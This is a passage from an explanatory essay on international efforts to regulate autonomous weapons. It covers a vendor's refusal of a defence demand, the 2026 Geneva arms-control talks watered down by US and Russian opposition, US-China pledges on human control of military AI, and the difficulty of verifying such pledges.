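A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a law. The Department found a willing supplier the same day. Anthropic did make the demand public, which allowed members of Congress to ask why the Department wanted full discretion over autonomous weapons. Companies will be less likely to publicise such demands if they expect to lose their defence business for objecting.

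### The United Nations talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. Many states hoped to do something similar for autonomous weapons at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, according to its news release *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

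The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank, from the viewpoint of someone who wanted a treaty:

1. The original text called for states to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which would mainly restate existing law. Nobody seemed sure what the term meant.
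3. During the night the protocol turned into "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning the text still said "negotiate" and still mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By half past three, states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. States have not agreed on the instrument's content or legal status, and either the United States or Russia can block it again at a later meeting.

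States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did in 1997 with the ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban made mines much harder to buy and sell, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia and felt threatened by it, gave notice that they were leaving. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure from members' security fears, and the war in Ukraine has given armies a reason to want drones that keep attacking when the enemy jams their signals.

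### What the United States and China said

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, Voice of America reported in November 2026 that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded that agreement. Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China gave a more general account, in which the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

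An earlier promise was narrower and firmer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Very few people can make that decision, and both governments have an obvious interest in keeping it away from software. In the later promise, "military decisions" covers everything from a nuclear launch to the choice of a truck to bomb. "Involved" is even looser than "appropriate", since it applies even to the colonel who approved the clinic in eight seconds.

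Two governments that agreed to keep humans in control of military AI could not check each other's compliance from outside. A 1972 agreement barred American and Soviet ships from harassing each other at sea, and each side could tell whether the other complied because a captain knows when another ship has cut across his bow. A drone strike, however, looks the same from the ground whether or not an officer approved it. Satellites can count drones and perhaps control stations, but they cannot detect a software update that switches a drone from supervised to autonomous operation.

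The sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed would help if both governments let inspectors hold the codes, but neither has offered to. As a more modest start, each side could write down which decisions its promise covers and let the other's officers watch an exercise in which a person has to approve or stop an attack. An exercise can be staged and would reveal little about a real war, but it would oblige both armies to have a procedure they could show. Each side could then ask about any strike that didn't seem to fit that procedure.
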